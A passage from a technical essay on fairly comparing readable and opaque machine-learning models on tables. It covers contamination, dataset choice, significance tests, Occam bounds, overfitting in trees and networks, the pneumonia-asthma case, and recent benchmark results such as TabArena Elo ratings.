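Researchers also put unequal work into the two sides. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) notes that researchers may find their favourite method best merely because they know how to get the most out of it. Work on the features also affects the comparison. For a data set on New York taxi trips, Tschalzev and colleagues added the difference between two dates as a feature. Simple steps like this often helped every model and shrank large differences between them. Researchers should therefore report how many hours people spent on the features, the description language and the settings, and whether those people had seen the test cases. As the promoter and pronunciation experiments showed, both sides also need the same information in a suitable form.

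Pretraining is another source of unequal information. A language model pretrained on text about heart disease has information that a decision tree trained on 300 patients lacks. This advantage is legitimate if the model will also have it in practice and the pretraining data don't contain the test cases, but the researcher should still report it.

In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) looked for such cases in the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about four million tables. The model was right 99.6% of the time on a data set about women's employment, but all 753 test rows were in its training data, along with their answers. Eight of the ten data sets on which it was most accurate were contaminated in some way. In one of these, the task was to predict the day of the week of a workout from its date and other details.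 Gorla and Puduppully found none of the workout records they searched for in the training data, but they did find 844 unrelated records that gave the weekday for one of the dates.

Searching for identical rows is not enough to find test tables that also appear in the pretraining data. *FlexTab* (2026) describes a check on a network pretrained on about 300,000 tables. Exact matching found 8 of the 158 test tables in that data, and a looser comparison of whole tables raised the number to 25.

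When a model's training data are secret, researchers can only check whether it has seen a data set by questioning it. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid some values in a row and asked models to pick the true ones from five options. Most models beat chance on four well-known data sets (Adult, Titanic, Iris and Credit) but not on four others. General knowledge about income or shipwrecks might be enough to beat chance, and failing to beat it does not prove that a model has never seen the data. Data published after the model's training ended are safer for testing both a network's predictions and a tree written by a language model.

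### Choosing data sets before seeing results

The choice of test problems can favour either side. The TabZilla researchers selected 36 data sets from a pool of 196 to bring out differences between models, so the gaps will tend to be larger than on typical problems. Erickson and colleagues did not select by results. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51, removing duplicates, tables made from images, artificial problems and data with leaks, among others.

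Advocates of simple models can make the opposite mistake by choosing problems that are too easy. In Sharma's experiments, three ordinary learners averaged an AUC above 0.99 on the Iris and Wine data, so even a perfect model could have improved on that average by less than 0.01. A comparison on such data will show no loss of performance from transparency, whether or not there is one elsewhere. Very noisy data, such as the COMPAS file, also leave little room for a gap between models.

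Two reference scores help readers judge how much room there was for improvement. One is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Gorla and Puduppully found that Tabula-8B was right 94.9% of the time on a data set about strokes, the same as this rule, and that it did no better than the rule on 65 of 165 data sets. The other is the score of a strong, well-tuned model. Tschalzev and colleagues suggest LightGBM, a fast boosted-tree program, with 100 settings and five-fold cross-validation. Without such a comparison, a simple model may look competitive only because the model it was tested against was not tuned. The network in the NeuroRule study, for example, was untuned.

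Hand's essay is the classic argument that complex methods gain less than they seem to. Hand took ten data sets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest classification methods, with the best published result for each. The measure was

share of gain = (m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T),

where m₀ is the error rate of always giving the most common answer, m_L that of the linear method and m_T that of the best method. The linear method achieved at least 85% of the possible gain on nine data sets and just under 85% on the tenth.

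But the same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. On an image segmentation data set, the error rate was 76% for the baseline, 8.3% for the linear method and 1.4% for the best method. The linear method achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over the baseline, yet it made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. Hand credits the statistician Willi Sauerbrei with pointing this out, and replies that such small differences may disappear in real use.

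A bank's records of personal loans illustrate that reply. Hand trained a linear model and a decision tree on 2,500 early customers and tracked how well each model did on later ones. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. Each loan ran for two years, so the bank would have reached roughly that customer by the time it knew how the training loans had ended. A test on customers from the same period as the training customers would have shown an advantage that the bank could hardly have used. The tree was the more complicated model here, so the example supports simple models more than readable ones.

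Other statisticians were only partly convinced. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that methods can be overhyped and still represent important progress. Stine, in another *Comment*, had expected more examples of complex models failing. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that advances had been substantial and accepted Friedman's example of reading zip codes, where the data probably change little over time. So the size of the gap in practice depends partly on how stable the problem is.

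### Whether a gap could be chance

Suppose that a network is right on 86% of 500 test cases and a tree on 84%. The two accuracies alone do not show whether the difference is likely to be chance. That depends on how often each model is right where the other is wrong:

| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 400 | 30 |
| Network wrong | 20 | 50 |

The 450 cases on which both models are right or both are wrong do not help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the other 50. If the models were equally good, each should win about half of these. With a small correction for counting whole cases, the statistic is

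(|30 − 20| − 1)² / (30 + 20) = 81/50 = 1.62.

The statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value is about 0.20, so equally good models would show a difference at least this large about one time in five, and the gap is not established. If only the network had been right on 11 cases and only the tree on one, the accuracies could have been the same 86% and 84%, but the statistic would have been 81/12 = 6.75 and the p-value about 0.009.

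A gap in accuracy may exist even when the test fails to establish it. In the first case, the 95% confidence interval for the network's advantage runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 percentage points. With the same proportions, the two-point gap would become significant at about 1,060 test cases. To claim that transparency does not reduce accuracy by a meaningful amount, a researcher should say in advance how large a loss would matter and then show that the interval excludes it.

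McNemar's test compares two trained models, but it does not show whether the learners would rank the same way on a different training sample. To find out, researchers need several splits and seeds, and they should report the spread of the scores as well as the mean. In Roth's experiments, changing the seed reversed the ranking of logistic regression and random forests 10.4% of the time.

The spread is easy to underestimate because the training sets in cross-validation overlap, so the scores are not independent. Roth tested the usual 95% interval, which divides the standard deviation of the five scores by √5, and found that it contained the score from a large separate sample only about 55% of the time. Without the division, the interval contained that score about 87% of the time.

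### Comparing over many data sets

An average over data sets can also mislead. If a tree beats a network by one point on nine data sets and loses by 20 points on the tenth, it loses by 1.1 points on average. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, adds that a point on one problem may not be comparable with a point on another, and that the common t-test is sensitive to outliers and unreliable with few data sets. Demšar recommends tests based on ranks.

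Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two learners. He illustrates it on 14 data sets with two versions of the tree learner C4.5, one with a fixed minimum number of examples in a leaf and one with that number tuned. Tuning raised the AUC on ten data sets, lowered it on two and made no difference on two. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks for the data sets where each version did better. The sums were 93 for tuning and 12 for the fixed value. With 14 data sets, the difference is significant if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so tuning even this one setting significantly improved the tree's AUC.

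The Friedman test ranks three or more learners on each data set and compares their average ranks. Ranks show which learner wins more consistently, but they give little indication of how much accuracy is lost by choosing another, because a 0.1-point win can count as much as a ten-point win. A study of the trade-off should therefore also report the typical gap in points and its range. It should also fix its accuracy measure in advance, since Roth found that the choice of measure changed the ranking of models on 31% of data sets.

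### A checklist

1. Before training anything, write down the data sets, the measures of accuracy and transparency, and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Split the data first, by date or by person if the intended use calls for it, and use only the training part for every later choice.
3. Give both sides the same information, and record the human effort spent on each.
4. Tune both sides with the same budget, and report it in trials, hours and, where relevant, money.
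5. List any pretraining data and search them for test cases and for the facts that would give the answers away.
6. Include the most common answer and one strong, well-tuned opponent as reference points.
7. Report all splits and seeds, with their spread, and say which searches ran out of time.
8. Give the size of the gap with an interval, using paired cases for one data set and ranks alongside the gaps for many.

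## Checking both learners for overfitting

Test cases reveal overfitting only after training. A theorem in "Occam's razor" (Blumer et al., 1987) limits in advance how wrong a model can be if it fits all its training examples. The limit depends on how many hypotheses the learner could have chosen from. The theorem supports a narrower claim than the one people often cite such results for, which is that simpler models should be more accurate.

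### The Occam bound

Suppose a learner's language contains |H| hypotheses, and the learner finds one that fits all m training examples. Call a hypothesis bad if it would be wrong on more than a share ε of new cases. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The language contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this to δ and solving for ε gives

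ε = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the language that fits all the examples misclassifies at most a fraction ε of new cases. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| Language | Hypotheses | Bound with 200 examples | Examples needed for a 10% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-rules over ten yes/no features | 3¹⁰ | 7% | 140 |
| Programs of 200 bits | 2²⁰⁰ | 71% | about 1,400 |
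| Networks with 10,000 weights of 32 bits | 2³²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | far above 100% | about 2.2 million |

There are 3¹⁰ and-rules because each rule can require, forbid or ignore each of the ten features. For the network, the formula gives a bound of 1,109, or about 111,000%, which guarantees nothing. The network could still do well. In the earlier example, six mushrooms and 28 possible rules also give a bound above 100%, but the learner found the right rule.

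The guarantee assumes that the training examples are a random sample of the cases the model will later classify. If the model misclassifies some training examples, the guarantee is weaker. Its error rate on new cases is then at most its training error rate plus √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m). For example, an and-rule that is wrong on 10% of 200 training examples could be wrong on up to 29% of new cases.

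The researcher must also fix the language before seeing the data. Suppose a researcher studies the 200 examples, designs a language of only ten rules, and finds that one of them fits perfectly. Putting |H| = 10 into the formula gives a bound of 2.6%, but this bound is invalid because other examples would have led the researcher to ten other rules, so the rule came from a much larger set. Adding a counting test or a new feature after noticing that it fits is the same mistake.

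The derivation doesn't require the hypotheses to be simple or readable. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that the classical theorems concern the set of models, and that a small set can consist entirely of complicated ones. A list of 59,049 networks fixed in advance would get the same 7% bound as the and-rules. Having few adjustable numbers doesn't make a set of models small either. The curves sin(αx) have only one, α, yet for any n they can produce every yes/no labelling of some set of n points.

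### How trees overfit

A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure also fits the noise. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random and each leaf holds one training example. The tree then gives the wrong answer for 10% of new cases, and the recorded label is also wrong for 10% of them. The answer and the label disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. A tree whose leaves each average over many examples could come close to 10% error, the lowest the noise allows.

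Leaves with few examples are unreliable even when every label is correct. If 60% of the cases that reach a leaf are positive, three random examples will all be positive 22% of the time, and thirty almost never will. Because a tree learner compares many splits, it often finds small leaves that look pure by chance. The Laplace estimate corrects for this by adding one imaginary example of each class. A leaf where all T examples are positive gets an estimated accuracy of (T + 1)/(T + 2), which is 80% for three examples and 97% for thirty. A reader who sees only the rule "if A and B, then yes" cannot tell whether it is based on three examples or thirty, so a published tree should give the number of training cases in each leaf.

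Repairing small leaves one at a time can make the whole model less accurate. Webb's *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* describes a 1989 experiment in which Holte, Acker and Porter narrowed rules with little support so that the rules no longer covered regions without training examples. The narrowed rules often made fewer errors on the cases they still covered, but the models as a whole made more.

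The usual remedy is pruning, which replaces a branch with a single leaf when the branch does not seem to improve predictions enough to justify its size. Webb reports the accuracy of C4.5 trees with and without pruning on 13 data sets, averaged over 100 random splits of each. Pruning raised test accuracy on nine of them, by up to 2.2 percentage points, and lowered it on one, by 0.3. On credit application records, it cut the average tree from 118 nodes to 51 and raised accuracy from 82.2% to 84.1%. However, Cullen Schaffer showed in the early 1990s that pruning improves accuracy for some kinds of concept and reduces it for others.

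### Whether the smaller tree is more accurate

Pruning usually lowers accuracy on the training set. Ross Quinlan, who developed ID3 and C4.5, made the stronger claim in 1986 that if two trees classify every training example correctly, the simpler one should classify more new cases correctly, because it is more likely to reflect the structure of the problem.

Murphy and Pazzani, in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, tested how tree size affects accuracy by building every decision tree that fitted the training examples, not just the one a greedy algorithm would find. Their main concept was "(X and Y and Z) or (A and B)", which needs a tree with at least eight tests. In each of 100 trials, they trained on 20 of the 32 possible cases and measured errors on the other 12. Trees with five tests were more accurate on average than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with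 six. From seven tests up to 16, the average error rose with size.

The result persisted when they discarded unrepresentative training sets. It occurs because no tree with fewer than eight tests can express this concept, so any smaller tree that fits the training cases must misclassify some other cases. When the concept was a single feature or two features joined by "and", the smallest trees were the most accurate.

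In 1,000 further trials on the main concept, the smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more likely to be the more accurate one, so these experiments do not favour large trees in general. But when the smallest tree that fitted the training data had six tests, a random tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time and equally accurate 21% of the time. Murphy and Pazzani still recommend preferring simple trees when nothing is known about the concept. They also explain that Blumer's theorem does not contradict their results, because it limits the error of a hypothesis from a small set but does not compare that hypothesis with others outside the set that also fit.

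Webb made trees larger without changing how they classified any training example. Suppose a leaf covers all cases with A ≤ 5 and contains three training examples, all positive and all with B ≤ 5. The tree also labels cases with A ≤ 5 and B > 5 positive, although no training examples fall in that region. If all five training examples with B > 5 are negative, the Laplace estimate for the negative label is 6/7, compared with 4/5 for the leaf's positive label. Webb's program therefore adds a test on B and labels the empty region negative.

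The program typically made trees about 50% larger. In 26 comparisons (pruned and unpruned trees on each of the 13 data sets), the larger trees were significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in two. The table shows average accuracy on three of the data sets, with the average number of nodes in brackets.

| Tree | Credit | Heart disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 82.2% (118) | 72.8% (67) | 70.2% (165) |
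| Unpruned, then enlarged | 83.0% (178) | 74.4% (100) | 71.3% (239) |
| Pruned | 84.1% (51) | 74.1% (45) | 72.2% (112) |
| Pruned, then enlarged | 84.6% (78) | 74.8% (68) | 72.8% (164) |

The most accurate trees here are the ones that Webb first pruned and then enlarged. Accuracy depends on whether the evidence supports each branch, and size alone is a poor guide to that. The 26 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each data set appears twice and three of the data sets describe the same thyroid patients. Still, the results undermine the idea that a small tree is more accurate because it is small. The better reason to want a small tree is that people can read it, and the researcher still has to measure whether its size reduces accuracy.

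### Networks that can memorise

Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, which by the usual reasoning should make them overfit badly. Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much such networks can memorise by replacing the training labels in standard image collections with random ones. One collection was CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories. The random labels had no relation to the images, but with unchanged settings the networks still fitted the CIFAR-10 training labels perfectly. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the error on new images rose with the share of random labels and approached 90%, the error rate expected from guessing among ten categories.

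This rules out a useful Occam bound for the whole set of networks. A learner that can fit every labelling of m images into ten categories must have at least 10ᵐ hypotheses. The bound is then at least ln(10ᵐ)/m = ln 10, or 230%, for any m. The same is true of decision trees without a size limit, which can give every distinct case its own leaf.

Yet the networks that memorised random labels also predicted well when trained on the true ones. When Zhang and colleagues turned off three standard techniques for preventing overfitting, accuracy on new images fell only slightly. A perfect fit to the training examples therefore doesn't mean that a network will predict badly on new ones.

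A large gap between training and test error does not prove overfitting. If 10% of labels are noise, a network that fits every training label has a training error of zero and a test error of at least 10%, however many examples it gets. Researchers should compare the learners' test errors, because a network with errors of 0% in training and 12% in testing is better than a tree with 13% and 14%, even though the network's gap is 12 points and the tree's is one.

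The size of the network also matters. Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that as a model's capacity grows, test error first falls and then rises, as textbooks describe. It peaks around the point where the model can only just fit all the training examples, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They found this pattern, called double descent, in decision trees and combinations of models as well as in networks. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several of these methods the second descent disappears under a better measure of capacity, but they did not examine deep networks. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the network's size over a wide range, because a network near the peak would make the symbolic learner look better than it is.

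Part of the explanation is that when many models fit the examples, the training procedure determines which one the learner returns. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the answer 2. Weights of 2 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do 5 and −3. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts here with both weights at zero and changes them by the same amount at every step, because the two features are equal. It therefore ends at 1 and 1, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though nobody programmed it to prefer that solution.

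A preference of this kind can also make fitting noise less harmful. Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in some linear models and simplified networks, the learned function splits into a simple part that is useful for prediction and a spiky part that fits the remaining noise in the training examples. A spike affects few new cases, whereas a wrong label in a tree's leaf affects every new case that reaches the leaf.

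### A built-in preference for simple functions

Some researchers think that neural networks are generally biased toward simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2023) attributes the networks' success to a bias toward functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, which short programs can produce. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that three ingredients are enough to explain why a perfect fit can be harmless: a flexible set of models, a requirement to fit the data, and a bias toward simple solutions among those that fit. Wilson and Izmailov had earlier reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, so the puzzle is not unique to neural networks.

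Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation is incomplete. The classical theory proves that training error is a reliable guide to test error when the set of models is small. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, which also depends on the language used to describe the model, as Domingos and others have pointed out. Someone who says that networks succeed because they prefer simple functions must still explain why functions that are simple in that language suit the problem. The world might be simple, or people might collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns.

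Bounds based on compression partly fill the gap. Suppose that each hypothesis has a code of L bits, fixed before training, and that no code is the beginning of another. Giving each hypothesis a share 2⁻ᴸ of the permitted failure probability δ changes the bound to

ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A network of 10,000 32-bit weights that fits 50,000 examples has a bound of 444%. Compressing it to 20,000 bits without changing its answers would lower the bound to 28%. Zhou and colleagues in 2019 and Lotfi and colleagues in 2022 refined this idea and obtained informative bounds for real networks. If the compression succeeds, the guarantee holds for that network. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, such bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible, so they rely on the data having enough structure.

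None of this shows that an accurate network has an accurate, readable equivalent. A model of 20,000 bits is still far too large for a person to follow, and small weights do not translate into a short list of rules. Short programs are not necessarily correct either, since they can fit a few examples and still compute the wrong thing.

In practice, a test set gives a better guarantee than any of these bounds. With 500 independent test cases, the true error is at most 5.5 percentage points above the test error, with 95% probability. This holds for both a tree and a network, because the researcher has chosen the model before the test, so |H| = 1. The guarantee also assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the test cases, which can be dangerously wrong in medicine.

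### The pneumonia case

In the 1990s, a US research project looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) compared eight models, including a neural network, a rule learner and logistic regression, using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. For each model, they selected the patients with the lowest predicted risk of death and counted how many had died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other whether the researchers selected 10% of the patients or 60%, and none differed significantly from that of logistic regression.

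Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the rule learner in more detail in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The doctors wanted about 99% of the patients labelled low-risk to survive, so the program penalized a missed death much more than an unnecessary hospital stay. At one setting, it labelled 1,521 test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died. This met the target, but overall accuracy was only 45% because the model labelled 2,395 survivors high-risk.

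However, all 1,521 patients had been treated in hospital, so the test set could not show how many would have died at home. Both papers state this limitation and the assumption that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home.

The misleading link between asthma and lower risk that Lipton describes came from this project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner found the link in one of the project's data sets, where most of the asthma patients had gone straight to intensive care. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, so this was not overfitting.

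The project's most accurate models were neural networks that learned several related tasks at once. Their AUC was 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the 14,199 patients. This is compatible with the near-tie in 1997, because the AUC measures how well a model ranks all patients, while the earlier comparison covered only those who seemed safest. The team still chose logistic regression because it considered the networks too risky for real patients.

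The team could have removed the asthma feature or retrained the networks without asthma patients, but the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially intensive care and therefore appear to be at low risk. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern, but they report no test of this. They could have checked by changing "asthma" from no to yes in each patient's record and seeing how the predictions changed.

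Two decades later, they trained an additive model on the same patients, with one curve for each of the 46 features and additional terms for ten pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. They did not retrain the neural networks, but with a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, those would have an AUC of about 0.86, roughly the same as the additive model. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from using exact values for features such as age, which experts had divided into ranges for the older method. When the additive model used these ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

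The asthma term was easy to find in the additive model, as were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. These conditions also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more intensive care. The heart rate curve had a different problem. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the records gave every normal or unmeasured heart rate as zero, which left no values in that range.

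### Whether readers make the predictions better

The additive model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death despite being transparent, but its transparency let people see the error and correct it, by removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Either change would probably have reduced measured accuracy on the hospital test set, because asthma patients in that set died less often. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original model is right for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under normal care, and needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

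How well such repairs work depends on the person reading the model. The data did not show how asthma patients fare at home, so experts would have had to guess how far to raise their predicted risk. People also tend to notice patterns that contradict what they know and overlook plausible ones. The 1990s team had readable models too, but according to Caruana and colleagues it did not recognise the problems with lung disease and chest pain. Its rule sets averaged 204 rules, and the program used a weighted vote when rules conflicted. A single rule about asthma was easy to read, but few people could have worked out the combined effect of all the rules. Even a network that predicts from named concepts can pass on shortcuts that the names do not reveal.

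An opaque model can also be examined, but it takes more work. In an additive model without pairwise terms, one curve shows a feature's whole effect on the score, so checking 46 features one at a time is easy. A feature's effect in a network can depend on many others at once, and checking the pairs alone takes 1,035 tests.

The pneumonia case is therefore good evidence that transparency helps people find faults that a test set cannot reveal, but it does not show that patients did better as a result. Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial in which a random subset of doctors would have a prediction model to help decide whom to treat at home. To isolate the effect of transparency, such a trial would also need a group of doctors with an opaque model that was equally accurate on past patients.

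## What comparisons show on tables of named attributes

On the pneumonia records, a readable additive model ranked patients about as well as the best neural networks. One table can't show how typical that result is, so other researchers have tested readable and opaque models on dozens or hundreds of tables. The performance gaps they report depend heavily on which readable model they compared with which opaque one.

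### One feature against a full tree

One of the oldest of these studies, Holte's *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993), tested almost the simplest model possible, a rule that classifies every case by a single feature. Holte's program, 1R, first cuts numeric features into intervals. For each feature, it then builds a rule that gives each value the most common answer among the training examples with that value, and it keeps the rule with the fewest training errors. Holte compared these rules with full C4.5 trees on 16 data sets, using 25 random splits of each. The table shows test accuracy in percent on five of the data sets.

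| Data set | Most common answer | One-feature rule | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Hypothyroidism | 95.2 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

Over all 16 data sets, the one-feature rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the trees. Much of this difference came from the chess and soybean data, and on the other 14 data sets the average difference was 3.1 points. A one-feature rule can divide cases into only as many groups as its feature has values, and 35 of the 36 features in the chess data have only two values.

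The small differences elsewhere have several causes. On breast cancer, even the tree was only 1.7 points better than always giving the most common answer, so a simpler model could lose little accuracy. On mushrooms, one feature nearly determines the answer. On hypothyroidism, the rule was less than two points less accurate than the tree but made about three times as many errors.

Holte also measured the accuracy of the best one-feature rule that 1R had built for each split, whether or not 1R had chosen it. These rules were 3.6 points more accurate than the chosen ones and only 2.1 points less accurate than the trees. So part of the gap between 1R and the trees came from picking the wrong rule, although Holte identified the best rules by their test accuracy, which exaggerates how good they were. Trees and one-feature rules are both symbolic, so the experiment measures how much accuracy is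 lost by using very short rules and doesn't compare either with a network.

### Small trees and short rule lists

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes for business readers a study that did include opaque models. The researchers fitted decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions to 90 yes/no problems and allowed each model at most seven parts, a limit based on research into short-term memory. The opaque models were random forests, support vector machines, neural networks with one hidden layer, and any tree, rule set or regression with more than 50 parts. The main score was F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model identifies.

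The best opaque model beat the best readable one on 62 of the 90 data sets. The difference was small on most data sets, but the opaque model did far better on a few and the readable model did far better on a few others. Small trees and rule sets each scored significantly worse overall than forests, networks and support vector machines.

INSEAD Knowledge presents the result more favourably, saying that a readable model could be used on almost 70% of the data sets without sacrificing accuracy. The opaque model was more accurate on about the same share of data sets, so the statement can be true only if small losses in accuracy are ignored.

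The design had biases in both directions. The researchers chose the best model on each side by test score, from up to six kinds of opaque model and three kinds of readable model, so the opaque side had more chances to win by luck. But the opaque models did not include boosted trees, which usually predict better than random forests on tables. The readable side might also have done better with an exact search for the best small tree. Training the small models on the best opaque model's answers, as NeuroRule does, improved them slightly, mainly on the data sets where the opaque model had won.

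There is less evidence on rule lists alone. On the COMPAS data, they were as accurate as random forests and boosted trees, but those data are so noisy that no learner could have done much better.

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, found a negative correlation between interpretability and accuracy. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays and lockdowns. For each type of model, they fitted one version with few parameters, one with many and one that they tuned. They then ranked all the models for interpretability, first by type on a published scale and then by number of parameters. Models with a better interpretability rank predicted worse among the readable types, but rank and accuracy were unrelated among the black boxes.

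This correlation is weak evidence about the accuracy gap because it compares readable models with one another, and some of them were deliberately small, so they would be expected to predict worse. The ranking is also crude. If linear models rank above trees, a linear model with a thousand inputs counts as more interpretable than a tree with three leaves. Obster and colleagues warn against generalising from their data, and they recommend the more interpretable model whenever two predict about equally well.

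### Additive models

A comparison whose only readable model is a small decision tree may leave out the strongest one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real data sets. On the 137 problems where the answer is a number, the Explainable Boosting Machine (an additive model) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) consistently did best. On the 79 yes/no problems, no method led consistently, and the measured properties of a data set did not predict which method would do best.

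The contrast probably arises because a tree with eight leaves can predict only eight different numbers, which limits it more when the answer is a price than when it is yes or no. Billa and colleagues did not test opaque models, so their study does not measure an accuracy gap, but it suggests that a comparison on numeric answers should include more than a single tree. They also found that methods that search for very compact models take much longer to train.

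Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven widely used learners on 20 data sets. They searched extensively for good settings, for a total of 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tables. A few data sets on which an additive model matches the best black box are enough to refute a strict trade-off, so the average gap could still be above zero.

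Comparisons also depend on which models count as additive. *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by much of the same team, included a network that first combines all the features and then fits curves to the combinations, so no single chart shows how one feature affects the prediction.

The TabArena benchmark that Erickson and colleagues introduced puts an additive model on the same scale as the strongest opaque ones. Its 51 data sets have between 4 and 1,776 features. It rates models by Elo, a system from chess in which the rating difference d between two models predicts how often the higher-rated one wins:

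expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%. The table gives ratings from June 2026, as reproduced in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. Every model except TabPFN-3 is an average over many tuned settings. The last column applies the formula to the additive model.

| Model | Elo | Expected wins for the additive model |
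|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained network) | 1673 | 9% |
| RealMLP (tuned network) | 1513 | 20% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1433 | 28% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1375 | 36% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (additive) | 1272 | – |
| Random forest | 1171 | 64% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 86% |

The additive model performs far better than a linear one and beats the random forest, which no person can follow. It loses to boosted trees more often than not, and to the best pretrained network, TabPFN-3, about ten times out of eleven. Transparency therefore appears to reduce performance when the opaque model is TabPFN-3, but not when it is a random forest.

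Even this additive model may be hard to read. It has one curve per feature, so with 1,776 features it has 1,776 curves, and averaging models that use different feature pairs produces a model that contains all of those pairs. Tuning it also took about seven times as long as tuning LightGBM.

TabArena doesn't provide a corresponding figure for trees or rule lists. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists the Explainable Boosting Machine and logistic regression among the benchmark's methods, but no single tree or rule list.

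### The strongest opaque models in late 2026

Boosted trees were the best predictors on tables for about two decades, but pretrained networks now outperform them on most small and medium-sized tables. These networks take in the labelled rows of a new table together with the rows to be predicted, and return their predictions in one pass. They do not adjust their weights to the new table or produce a rule for it.

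In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) describe training their largest model, which has 214 million weights, entirely on artificial tables. To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, passes values through it, and may add noisy measurements and missing entries. Because the training data contain no real tables, the model cannot have memorised test cases from them. Qu and colleagues used parts of TabArena to guide development, but the model also ranks first on five benchmarks they had not used this way.

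In October 2026 this model had the highest Elo of any single model on TabArena, at 1962, just ahead of LimiX-2, another pretrained model, at 1952. The two beat each other about equally often. The best tuned networks and boosted trees were more than 300 points behind even the smallest Kumo model, so they would be expected to lose at least 85% of comparisons with it.

Elo measures how often a model wins, but not by how much. TabArena also reports improvability, which evaluma's *Distance from the Best* defines as the average percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to match the best model on each data set. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an improvability of 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5, 14.3% for the tuned RealMLP network and 16.4% for tuned LightGBM. If LightGBM had an AUC of 0.900 on some data set, reducing its error by 16.4% would raise its AUC to about 0.916, so a model can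 win nearly every time by only 0.01 or 0.02 AUC.

Improvability can also exaggerate small differences. On a nearly solved problem, raising the AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the error. Prior Labs attributes most of the remaining difference between TabPFN-3.5 and a rival to two such data sets, one on contamination in hazelnut spread and one on bankruptcy among Polish companies.

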